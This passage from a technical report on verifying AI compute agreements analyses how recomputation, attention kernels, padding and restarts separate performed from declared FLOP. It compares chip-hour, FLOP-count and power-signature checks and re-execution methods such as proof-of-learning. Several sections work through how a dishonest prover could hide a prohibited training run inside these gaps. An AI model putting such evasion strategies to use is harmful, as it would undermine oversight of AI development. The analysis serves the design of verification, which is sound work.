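Some developers include the repeated multiplication when they report a kernel's speed. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), which presents an attention kernel for biological models, counts the backward pass as 2.5 times the forward pass, with 2 for the gradients and 0.5 for recomputation. A prover who added up figures like these would declare hardware FLOP for attention, while one who used the standard formula would declare model FLOP.

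Full recomputation and FlashAttention can also each repeat the same work. If chips run a whole layer forward again and then use FlashAttention for the backward pass, attention takes two matrix multiplications in the first forward pass, two in the second and five in the backward pass. The total is nine instead of six, so the recomputation ratio for attention is 1.5.

### How much recomputation developers use today

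Recomputation is still standard in 2026. In *Know What You Need*, Ahmed and Oyallon (2026) call it essential for scaling up training, but say it can require a prohibitive amount of compute for the layers that multiply activations by weights. Nvidia's training software still lets users recompute whole layers in all or part of the model, though Nvidia's documentation page *Activation Recomputation* warns that this adds a lot of computation.

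Developers often try to avoid that overhead. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a large language model, describes early experiments in which full recomputation slowed training by several tens of percent. The team chose to recompute only the feed-forward layers and one part of attention, which together used most of the activation memory.

The report calls this "selective", but it differs from the low-overhead method that Korthikanti and colleagues proposed. Feed-forward layers contain a large share of a model's weights. In a layer with GPT-3's proportions, repeating the whole feed-forward block would add about 22 percent to the operations, compared with about 1 percent for recomputing the attention scores. A verifier could therefore learn very little about the size of the gap from a declaration that a run used selective recomputation.

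*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method that gives the model's developers even finer control over what to recompute. They mark individual arrays of numbers in the code, and the software finds the smallest set of operations that will reproduce each one. The recomputation ratio then depends on these marks as well as on the model's design.

The amount of recomputation also depends on the chips. The system in *Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training* (2026) first estimates how much memory would be left over if attention were fully recomputed, then uses that memory to store the activations that save the most computation per unit of memory. The same model would therefore need less recomputation on chips with more memory.

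Even chips in the same run can have different ratios of performed to declared operations. Korthikanti and colleagues found that in a pipeline, many of the later groups of chips had enough memory to avoid recomputation entirely, because they had fewer batches waiting for a backward pass. They also tested a version that stored all activations for some batches and recomputed them for others, depending on how much memory was free.

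Approximate methods could shrink the gap further. Ahmed and Oyallon use information from the first forward pass to recompute only the most important components of each layer. When they recomputed only two-thirds of the components in both the attention and feed-forward layers of a small model (488 million parameters), its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.5 percent. If the method repeated two-thirds of the forward pass throughout a model, the ratio would fall from 1.33 to about 1.22. A verifier who allows for repeated operations therefore can't safely use the same ratio for every run.

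### What chip counters found in real training runs

Most published recomputation ratios come from formulas, but *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares declared figures with measurements from the chips. The researchers, who are Nvidia engineers, used counters built into the company's chips that record the share of time the matrix multiplication circuits are active. To estimate utilisation, they multiplied this share by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. The estimate includes repeated operations, so it is close to HFU.

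One of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter world model, which generates images and videos that follow the laws of physics, on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The training software logged an MFU of 26 percent, but the counters showed 34 percent. Pedersen and colleagues expected a difference of only one or two percentage points. They found that the run used full recomputation, which the software's formula had left out. When they corrected the formula, the logged figure rose to 33 percent.

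The correction multiplied the logged figure by about 1.27, slightly less than the theoretical ratio of 4/3. Multiplying by 4/3 would have given 34.7 percent, and rounding alone does not explain the difference. Perhaps some parts of the model were outside the layers that the chips recomputed. The result comes from a single run, but it is good evidence that the theoretical ratio is roughly right in practice.

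The study also compared logged MFU with the counters on 608 training jobs that used Nvidia's H100 chips. The averages were 25.1 and 25.0 percent, but the two measures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points on individual jobs. Some of the largest differences came from declared counts that were too high.

The most extreme example was a mixture-of-experts model training on 288 chips. Its software logged an MFU of 54.27 percent, apparently among the highest in the fleet, but the hardware counters measured 25.58 percent. The model compressed its activations from a width of 2,048 to 512 before sending them to the expert layers, while the software's formula assumed the full width. Correcting the width lowered the logged MFU to 18.45 percent, which means the software had overstated the model FLOP almost threefold. The counter reading was still 1.39 times the corrected figure. Full recomputation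 with a little padding could produce a ratio of that size, but the study does not identify the cause.

A second formula treated every layer of a mixed design as an ordinary attention and feed-forward layer. The software logged 24.51 percent, while the counters measured 15.56 percent.

A declared count that is too high is a more serious problem than one that is too low, because the excess can hide a run, just as declaring fictitious work can. The Nvidia errors appear to have been honest mistakes, and the developers had every reason to want accurate numbers.

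### Padding and restarts

Chips also perform some operations that contribute nothing to the result. They multiply large matrices in fixed-size blocks called tiles, and fill any incomplete tile with zeros. If the tiles are 256 entries wide, a matrix 4,100 entries wide needs 17 of them, and the chip does the work for 4,352 entries, about 6 percent more than necessary.

Pedersen and colleagues measured the extra work on H100 and GB200 chips. For square matrices at least 4,096 entries wide, it averaged 2 to 3 percent if the width was a multiple of 128, and about 5 percent if they chose the width at random. The maximum was about 12 percent. For matrices less than 512 entries wide, it could exceed 50 percent, but large models rarely use matrices that small.

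Training data can contain padding too. Developers pack documents into sequences of equal length and sometimes fill the remaining space with meaningless tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, reports that padding can be substantial in one stage of training. Beam's developers changed their software so that the expert layers skip padding tokens. If a prover multiplies the full sequence length by six times the number of parameters, it declares operations for padding that the chips may have skipped. If it counts only real tokens, it leaves out operations on any padding that the chips did process.

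Restarts add training operations that don't contribute to the final model. When a chip fails, the run usually goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps since then. If a run fails twice a day and saves a copy every hour, it loses half an hour of work per failure on average, or one hour a day. The chips then perform about 4 percent more operations than the steps that produced the final model required. In Beam's training, every restart reads the data in the same order, so the repeated steps use the same text.

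### Attention that the formula counts but the chips skip

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a mask hides all the later tokens and makes about half of the attention scores unnecessary. The formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* still counts all the scores, but modern kernels skip much of the masked half. For instance, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell chips that skips blocks of scores if the mask hides them completely.

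Packing several documents into one sequence can make the difference larger. Beam's training used sequences of about 16,000 tokens, and each token could attend only to tokens in its own document. If a sequence of 16,384 tokens contains eight documents of equal length, only one-eighth of the score table is relevant, and masking later tokens halves that. The standard formula would then count 16 times as many attention operations as an ideal kernel performs.

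*LazyFlash* goes further and skips some blocks of the backward pass at random. The probability of skipping a block depends on the size of its gradients, and the method gives the remaining blocks more weight to compensate.

The next table shows how these effects combine in a model with GPT-3-style layers and a width of 8,192. The declared count for each layer is proportional to 72 + 12s/h, where s is the sequence length and h is the width. With full recomputation and FlashAttention, the chips perform 96 + 18s/h on the same scale, or 96 + 9s/h if the kernel skips exactly half of the attention work. The table ignores padding, restarts and the output layer.

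| Sequence length | FlashAttention only | FlashAttention and full recomputation | The same, but skipping the masked half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| 8,192 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| 32,768 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 131,072 | 1.12 | 1.45 | 0.91 |

In the last row, two training runs with the same declared count and the same recomputation method have ratios of 1.45 and 0.91, depending only on whether the kernel skips masked scores. In the second run, the chips perform fewer operations than the prover declares, even though they repeat the whole forward pass. A verifier therefore needs to know which operations a declared count includes.

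### Is a ratio of 1.5 realistic?

The earlier example of 10^25 declared FLOP and 1.5 × 10^25 performed comes from Scher and Thiergart. They attribute the difference to substantial recomputation and offer the numbers as an illustration, not a measurement. Full recomputation alone would bring the total to only 1.33 × 10^25, and the chips would have to perform 12.5 percent more than that to reach 1.5 × 10^25.

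Several of the smaller causes could together raise the ratio of actual to declared operations to 1.5. With sequences of 32,768 tokens, FlashAttention and full recomputation together give a ratio of 1.40 if the kernel doesn't skip masked scores. Incomplete tiles might add 3 percent and restarts 4 percent, which would raise the ratio to 1.50. Recomputation alone could also produce a ratio of 1.5 if the chips had so little memory that they repeated the whole forward pass once and half of it again, performing nine operations per parameter and token instead of six.

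An honest prover could therefore reach a ratio of 1.5, but that seems high for an ordinary run. Full recomputation with short sequences gives about 1.43, with the same allowances for tiles and restarts. The world-model run had a ratio of about 1.31, measured by the chips' own counters, and a run that recomputes only its attention scores could stay below 1.1.

If a verifier accepts too high a ratio, the prover can hide undeclared training. Suppose the verifier accepts 1.5 for runs whose actual ratio is 1.33. For every 6 × 10^25 FLOP of declared training, the verifier would expect the chips to perform 9 × 10^25, but the declared work would need only 8 × 10^25. The prover could use the remaining 10^25 for a prohibited run, and the total would still match what the verifier expected.

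## How can the accounts balance when operations are repeated?

To balance the accounts, the verifier has to estimate how many operations the chips repeated, or measure something that already includes the repeats. Scher and Thiergart, who pointed out the difficulty, refer readers to Baker and colleagues, who set out three options. The verifier can count chip-hours and assume that the prover trained efficiently (option A), count the operations the chips performed and allow for some recomputation (option B), or check that physical measurements of the chips match the declared work (option C). In each case the verifier also needs re-execution or another method to confirm that the declared work took place. None of the options is yet reliable for large training runs.

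### The three options

In option A, the verifier measures the chip-hours the prover used, then calculates how many an efficient prover would have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

The verifier assumes a high MFU so that a prover cannot gain spare time by training faster than expected. Recomputation matters here only because it lowers an honest prover's MFU.

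In option B, the verifier estimates the hardware FLOP, for instance by multiplying the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per joule. It then works out how many of those operations the declared work explains:

hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × allowed recomputation ratio

Baker and colleagues write the ratio as HFU/MFU. A lower ratio is more cautious, and the most cautious is 1, at which the prover gets no credit for repeated operations.

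Option C relies on physical signatures, the patterns that a workload leaves in measurements such as power draw or data traffic over time:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours whose signature matches a verified workload

The verifier can learn a workload's signature by running the workload on similar chips, or the prover can predict the signature from a model of the workload. Repeated operations are part of the signature, so the verifier doesn't have to estimate a recomputation ratio.

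### A declared run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the agreement in the earlier example allows runs above 10^25 FLOP if the verifier approves them first. The prover declares an approved run of 4 × 10^25 model FLOP, which used full recomputation and reached an MFU of 40 percent. That is a realistic figure, since *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites an MFU of 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100 chips. The run takes

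4 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.40) = 27.8 million chip-hours

With full recomputation, the chips perform 5.33 × 10^25 operations, 4/3 as many as the prover declares, so their HFU is 53.3 percent. The verifier has confirmed that the prover's chips were switched off for the other 15.4 million chip-hours.

If the verifier uses option B with a ratio of 1, the declared run accounts for only 4 × 10^25 operations. The remaining 1.33 × 10^25 would be more than enough for a prohibited run, although the prover has done nothing wrong. With a ratio of 4/3, the accounts balance. But a prover that avoided recomputation would need only 4 × 10^25 operations for the declared run. It could use another 1.33 × 10^25 for secret training, and the accounts would still balance.

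If the verifier uses option A and assumes an MFU of 50 percent, it credits the run with 22.2 million chip-hours. The remaining 5.56 million are just enough for a prohibited run of 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier assumed 40 percent instead, it would clear the honest prover, but a prover able to reach 50 percent could then hide the prohibited run.

| Verifier's assumption | Unexplained work if the prover is honest and uses full recomputation | Work a more efficient prover could hide with nothing left unexplained |
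|---|---|---|
| Option B, ratio of 1 | 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Option B, ratio of 1.05 | 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Option B, ratio of 4/3 | None | 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Option A, MFU of 50% | 5.56 million chip-hours, enough for 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Option A, MFU of 40% | None | 10^25 FLOP |

The more efficient prover in the table avoids recomputation under option B and reaches an MFU of 50 percent under option A. Even 50 percent may not be cautious enough, because if the chips performed operations at the same rate without recomputation, their MFU would equal their HFU of 53.3 percent.

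Choosing a ratio between 1 and 4/3 does not solve the problem. The honest prover's chips perform 5.33 × 10^25 operations. A cheat who avoids recomputation performs 5 × 10^25, with 4 × 10^25 going to the declared run and 10^25 to the prohibited one. Any rule that accepts the honest prover's total would also accept the cheat's, which is smaller.

The accounts can balance whenever full recomputation of the declared work would add at least as many operations as a prohibited run needs. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, this becomes possible at 3 × 10^25 FLOP of declared training. Below that level, the verifier can set a threshold that separates honest provers from those hiding a prohibited run, if it can measure the totals precisely enough. If honest provers never exceeded a ratio of actual to declared FLOP of 1.05, the level would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

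The verifier also has to know whether the declared count already includes the repeats. The verifier can calculate the count from the declared model, data and code, or rerun parts of the program and count with profiling software or the chips' own counters. A calculation usually leaves out recomputation, chip counters include it, and training software can do either. After Pedersen and colleagues corrected the formula for their world model, the figure labelled MFU was closer to HFU. In the example, software corrected this way would report 5.33 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier that multiplied this by 4/3 would credit the prover with 7.11 × 10^25 operations, 1.78 × 10^25 more than the chips performed.

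### Why options A and B conflict for training

Baker and colleagues say that a verifier can combine any of the three options, except that A cannot be combined with B for training. In option A, the cautious assumption is that the prover reached the highest MFU it could. In option B, the cautious assumption is that MFU equals HFU, meaning the chips repeated no operations.

An honest training run can rarely achieve both a recomputation ratio of 1 and the best possible MFU, because some recomputation, such as FlashAttention's, makes training faster. A prover that trains as fast as possible will usually have a ratio above 1.

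The conflict is about what the verifier can expect of an honest prover, so the verifier can still use both calculations as upper limits on hidden work. In the example, the limit on secret training is 10^25 FLOP under option A and 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP under option B. If the verifier trusted both results, it could use the smaller one, and an honest prover would have to meet only one of the two standards.

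### Why inference is easier

Inference has no backward pass, so it needs no activation recomputation, and the verifier can use option B with a ratio of 1. If the prover had spent its 27.8 million chip-hours on inference and performed 5.33 × 10^25 operations, it could have declared all of those operations.

The declared count still has to be complete. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates inference compute as two operations per active parameter and token, which leaves out attention's multiplications of activations by each other. In a model with GPT-3's dimensions, these multiplications would add about 8 percent if each token attended to 6,000 others, and about 135 percent if it attended to 100,000. A prover that used this formula for long documents could set off a false alarm unless it added the attention term.

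Inference can also repeat operations when a server processes the same text again instead of reusing stored results. A dishonest prover could claim to have repeated work that it did only once. Baker and colleagues suggest checking declarations for near-duplicates and requiring provers to make reasonable use of caching, so that duplicates are rare.

Option A is a poor fit for inference, because an honest prover's utilisation can be very low. Memory speed usually limits text generation, leaving the chip's arithmetic circuits idle much of the time. A prover may also accept lower utilisation to give customers faster answers. If inference ran at an MFU of 10 percent and the verifier assumed 50 percent, four-fifths of the chip-hours would remain unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers could confirm that they received fast answers, which would give the verifier a reason to accept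 lower utilisation.

### Estimating the best achievable MFU

For option A to work on training, the verifier needs a good estimate of the best MFU the prover could have reached. Baker and colleagues suggest starting from results for similar workloads on similar clusters, then refining the estimate with theoretical models of the hardware. They expect significant errors may remain.

Whether an honest prover passes depends on how far the verifier's assumed MFU exceeds the MFU the prover achieved. Suppose the verifier works out that the best possible MFU for the declared run is 43 percent, the top of the range for Llama 3.1, and the prover reached 38 percent, the bottom. The declared run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would then leave enough unexplained chip-hours for another 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about half a prohibited run, so the prover would pass. In general, a prover that declares 4 × 10^25 FLOP passes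 if the assumed MFU is less than 1.25 times its own.

Other honest runs are far less efficient. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21 percent for steady pretraining and 18 percent on average, because training was slow for a while after each restart. At 18 percent, 27.8 million chip-hours would yield only 1.8 × 10^25 model FLOP. A verifier that assumed 50 percent would calculate that this work needed only 10 million chip-hours, leaving 17.8 million unaccounted for, which is enough for three prohibited runs.

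Even Beam's own steady speed would be slightly too strict as a standard for the whole run. If the verifier reran a few steps, measured an MFU of 21 percent and applied it to the whole run, about 14 percent of the chip-hours would remain unexplained. The verifier therefore needs an MFU estimate for this model on these chips, with an allowance for restarts.

The verifier could also help the prover become more efficient. If the prover in the example raised its MFU from 40 to 45 percent, the unexplained work under an assumed MFU of 50 percent would fall from 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the run would take 3.1 million fewer chip-hours. Reducing recomputation is one way to raise MFU, and it also helps with option B because it brings the number of operations performed closer to the declared count.

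The drawback, as before, is technology transfer to a rival. Baker and colleagues point out that training could at most double in speed, because it commonly reaches an MFU of around 50 percent already. That seems only partly reassuring, since a state worried about its rival's AI progress would hardly welcome even a 10 percent improvement.

A prover might also discover a faster training method that the verifier had not foreseen. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring the chips' physical signatures as well, because a change in the algorithm could produce an unexpected pattern.

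A simpler variant of option A could come into use sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's compute use twice a year. If a company cannot measure utilisation, it would multiply the customer's billed chip-hours by a default utilisation rate. The paper defines FLOP as operations performed, including repeats, so a default based on published MFU figures would be too low for customers that recompute. For the run in the example, a default of 40 percent would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5.33 × 10^25. That error could be acceptable in an audit meant to flag unusually large customers, but the method is not precise enough to rule out a hidden run.

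### Capping or banning recomputation

Under option B, the agreement could limit how much provers recompute. The verifier would not have to police the limit separately, because any operations above it would count as unexplained.

A low cap seems practical for many training runs. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), recomputing only selected operations adds less than 5 percent to the computation. In mixture-of-experts models, recomputing whole layers also makes chips repeat the exchange of data between experts, so developers already have a reason to avoid it. With a cap of 1.05, a prover that declared 4 × 10^25 FLOP could gain at most 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of a prohibited run, by recomputing less than the cap allows.

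Some honest provers would struggle to stay under such a cap. Provers with older chips have less memory, so they need to recompute more. Others depend on software that doesn't let them choose which operations to recompute. *Fine-grained MoE Load Balancing with Linear Programming* (2025), for example, recomputed whole layers when using the DeepSpeed software, because it did not support selective recomputation.

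Long texts are another problem, because FlashAttention alone can then push the ratio above 1.05. The verifier could allow for this by including attention's repeated multiplication in the declared count.

The cap would also have to allow for wasted operations unrelated to recomputation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) tested a method of running expert layers that reserves 25 percent more space than the experts need on average and performs operations on the empty space too. The method was faster than one without this waste when each expert had few tokens to process, so an honest developer might choose it. If expert layers made up two-thirds of a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the empty space would add about 6.7 × 10^24 operations.

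A complete ban on recomputation is harder to justify than a low cap, which gives the verifier most of the benefit while burdening the prover much less. Baker and colleagues say that requiring HFU to equal MFU would make training substantially less efficient. For GPT-3, forbidding even the recomputation of attention scores would remove about 1 percent from the verifier's uncertainty but require the prover to have more than three times as much memory for activations. It would also rule out FlashAttention.

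### Declaring the recomputation setting

The verifier could ask each prover what it recomputed instead of applying the same cap to everyone. A simple setting in the training software often determines this. The system in *Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training* chooses which attention activations to keep when training starts and doesn't change that choice afterwards, so one declaration would cover the run.

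Other systems could need a running log. *Fine-grained MoE Load Balancing with Linear Programming* describes software that can change what it recomputes during training. It can recompute whole mixture-of-experts layers when some experts have far more work than others, and only the feed-forward part when the load is more even. The ratio would then vary with the data.

The verifier could check a declaration by rerunning a sample of training steps on its own chips with the declared setting and counting the operations. In the example, it would measure a ratio of about 4/3, and the accounts would balance.

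A chip that recalculates an activation gets essentially the same number it would have stored, so recomputation doesn't change the model's final weights. By re-executing the declared training steps, a verifier can confirm them and count the operations they require under a given recomputation setting, but it can't tell from matching weights which setting the prover used. A prover could declare full recomputation, store its activations instead, and use the time it saved for something else.

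When Korthikanti and colleagues tested a trillion-parameter model, their improved method shortened each training step by 24 percent compared with full recomputation. If the same saving applied, a prover that declared full recomputation but used the faster method would free 24 percent of its chip-hours. For the run in the example, that would be about 6.7 million chip-hours, more than a prohibited run needs. Some of the improvement came from dividing the work differently, so reducing recomputation alone would save less.

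Baker and colleagues recognise that a prover might overstate its recomputation ratio, so their formula for option B uses a low estimate. They also suggest that provers might submit both a version of their code that is structured for easy inspection and the fast original, which the verifier would use to count operations. The verifier would check that the two give similar outputs. The inspectable version would help the verifier understand the code, but a prover could still submit a wasteful "original" that it never ran.

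A safer rule would credit only the smallest amount of recomputation that would have let the run fit on the prover's chips, whatever the prover declared. The verifier could rerun a few steps with several settings and use the setting that needs the fewest operations. Honest provers would have to choose their settings carefully, because they would get no credit for unnecessary repeats. The verifier would also need considerable engineering skill, or a prover might find a more efficient set-up than the verifier did.

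### Could signatures settle the question?

Option C could in principle show whether a prover recomputed, because an additional forward pass lengthens each training step and changes its power draw pattern. If all 27.8 million chip-hours matched the pattern of the declared run with full recomputation, the verifier could account for all of them.

Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might be able to fit a workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same signature. Recomputation seems like a good opportunity to do this. A recomputed forward pass consists of the same kinds of calculation as any other forward pass, so a dishonest prover could store the activations instead of recomputing them, and run part of a secret training job when the verifier expects recomputation. The secret job would also need backward passes, which might look different, but they too consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

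Researchers have not yet tried to tell one declared training run from the same run with a second one hidden inside it, which is probably much harder than the cases they have tested. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports detecting hidden training on a single H200 chip, but the declared work was always inference or idle time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated power readings to look for a large training run in place of declared inference.

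Changing settings would also complicate option C. If the software switched between two levels of recomputation, the verifier would need a signature for each level and would have to know when to expect each one.

### Which option suits which case

For a cluster that only runs inference, option B is best in principle because the verifier can use a ratio of 1, but the operations are hard to measure. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that a power meter and a check of the number format could leave room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times a machine's capacity. Until verifiers have a better way to count operations, option C looks more promising for inference.

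For a large training run of a familiar kind, option A is probably the most practical. Chip-hours are much easier to measure than operations, and developers have published MFU figures for many models. Option A is unreliable for new types of model because nobody knows their best achievable MFU. Option B would be a good alternative for training if the verifier could trust the chips' counters and the prover accepted a low cap on recomputation.

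Clusters that mix training and inference create a further problem for option B, because the same power readings can correspond to different amounts of work. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. The first server's readings fit either 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 FLOP of workload B, and the second server's fit either 200 FLOP of A or 100 FLOP of B. A prover could perform 200 FLOP on each server and declare only 100 on each.

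One proposal is for the verifier to reject a declaration if the same readings could also be explained by an arrangement that does more training and more inference. An honest prover would normally choose the more productive arrangement anyway. Keeping training and inference on separate clusters would avoid much of this ambiguity, but the prover could no longer move chips between them as demand changed.

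No method that relies on an estimated ratio or MFU works for very large fleets. A million chips could perform 3.9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 50 percent utilisation. If they did nothing but training, even a cap of 1.05 would leave room for more than 18 hidden runs of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a single run, the verifier would have to know the ratio to within about 0.26 percent, but restarts alone can change it by several percent. The parties would have to set a higher limit, or keep most of the chips in small isolated groups that the verifier can exclude without estimating what they did.

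## How can a verifier check that the declared work was done?

The main safeguard against declared jobs that never ran is partial re-execution, in which the verifier reruns randomly chosen pieces of a job. For a training run, the verifier starts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), repeats the training steps up to the next checkpoint, and compares the two sets of weights. For inference, the verifier runs a sample of prompts through the declared model again. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for many non-AI jobs. A verifier can rerun part of a physics simulation between two saved states, or repeat the analysis of a few molecules in a search for new drugs.

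A matching rerun shows that the declaration is faithful, meaning that the declared job produces the declared results. The verifier also needs the declaration to be unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced it without running the job. Suppose a prover declares that its chips added up every whole number from one to a billion. The declaration is faithful if the total is right, but it isn't unique, because a short formula gives the same total in one step. A rerun wouldn't reveal this shortcut, so the verifier has to restrict which declarations it accepts, for example by requiring a training run to start from random weights.

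### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

Rerunning parts of a model's training to check it began as a way to settle who owns the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers save checkpoints during training and record which data they used at each step. If someone stole the model, the developer could give this record to a verifier, who could rerun parts of the training. The thief would have only the finished weights, and the paper argued that working backwards from those to a convincing record would take at least as much compute as training the model.

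The tests used two small image classifiers, each trained for 78,000 steps. Chips round numbers slightly differently each time, so a repeated run drifts away from the original. For the smaller classifier, the drift after one step was about 0.001 of the distance between two independently trained models. After the whole run it was about 0.96 of that distance, so the copy was almost as different as an unrelated model. A verifier therefore has to rerun short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint every 390 steps or so, which many developers would do anyway, kept the drift well below that distance.

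Shavit adapted the idea for governments in 2023. In his design, each chip saves a copy of its share of the weights at random times, about once every ten days in his example. It also stores a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The prover must later supply a training record that leads to those weights. This ties the record to a particular chip, which proof-of-learning does not do. Shavit did not test the design and left open how to confirm that a training record is genuine.

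*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method called proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning only has to stop a prover from faking a record with less compute than the original run used, while proof-of-training-data is meant to work even if the prover is willing to use more. The prover calculates a random seed from hashes of its whole dataset, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order, so the prover cannot choose a convenient one.

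They also found that language models do better for a while on text they have just been trained on than on similar text they have not seen. This difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, and it did in both a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and public models with up to a billion parameters. By checking for the jump on 1 percent of the data, a verifier could detect when a prover had skipped as little as 5 percent of a segment. This is useful for compute accounting because skipped training is compute that the prover declared but did not use.

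The memorisation test missed undeclared extra data because the verifier does not know which text to test. Rerunning the segment revealed the additions in the experiments. The new tests used 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting segment reruns. With 18 segments, as in the GPT-2 experiment, each rerun uses another 5.6 percent.

Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics and acknowledge that small additions could go unnoticed. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead check how the model generated the data, but they do not offer a tested method.

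### Rounding differences between honest runs

Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

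Their own method allows for these differences statistically. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, but if the prover and verifier use the same random seed, they should nearly always choose the same one. In tests with honest providers, over 98 percent of tokens matched. When a provider used a compressed version of the model with 4-bit weights, the method detected it almost perfectly after as few as 300 tokens. A variant that compares the models' internal activations needed as few as two. A compressed model can run faster, so a prover that secretly used one could finish its declared inference early and have spare chip time.

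The method works less well if the verifier has to allow for several types of chip. In that case, a slight increase in the randomness of its output was hard to distinguish from rounding differences for one of the three models tested. The problem went away when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that most of the variation in inference that appears random is deterministic. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model between chips were the same. The exceptions came from a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. The study also used ordinary processors to imitate the rounding of Nvidia's chips. The imitation exactly matched a 4-billion-parameter model's feed-forward calculations on four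 types of chip, and all 71 million values captured in a test of the model's attention calculations.

With exact matching, the verifier no longer has to decide how much difference to tolerate. It could also detect undeclared requests that a chip processed alongside the declared ones, because the number of requests in a batch can affect the rounding. Some software removes this effect, so the paper suggests that an agreement could require provers to use software that keeps it.

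Training is harder to reproduce, and the bit-exact study did not test it. The backward pass often uses programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, although developers can choose programs that add them in a fixed order. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training anyone can replay bit for bit, even on a different kind of processor, but its matrix multiplications ran several times slower than with standard software.

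In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report a much smaller overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. Their task was probably easier, because their results did not have to match across different kinds of processor. They also warn that when developers split individual layers between chips, as they often do for large models, the available settings for exact reproducibility can cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent.

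For most large training runs, approximate comparison still looks more practical. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and accepts differences within a range set by experiment, because its developers consider exact replay difficult in training software built for speed. *SciCheck* (2026) reruns a few short segments that the prover committed to in advance, and also checks whether the whole run looks like genuine training.

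### How many pieces must the verifier check?

If a share p of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,000 randomly chosen records has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. So if 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of the records are false. The same number of checks is about as informative for a billion records as for a million.

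For inference, this many checks take very little compute. By the method in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One of the chips in the earlier examples could do that in about two hours.

Checking training takes much more compute. If the prover divides a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP into 10,000 equal segments, rerunning one takes about 2,200 chip-hours, and rerunning 3,000 takes 30 percent as much compute as the whole run. Shorter segments would take less compute to check, but the prover would have to store more checkpoints. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, so even 10,000 copies would fill 8.1 petabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could retrain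 a segment chosen by the verifier and save checkpoints more often, so that the verifier has to rerun only a small part of it.

The formula holds only if the prover commits to its records before learning which ones the verifier will check, and every false record fails when checked. If checks catch only half of the false records they examine, 3,000 clean checks support an upper limit of 0.2 percent on the share of false records, instead of 0.1 percent. Honest records may also fail occasionally. If this happens once in 10,000 checks, an honest prover has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000. If the verifier finds one failure that it cannot explain, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent.

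### A small share of records can hold much of the compute

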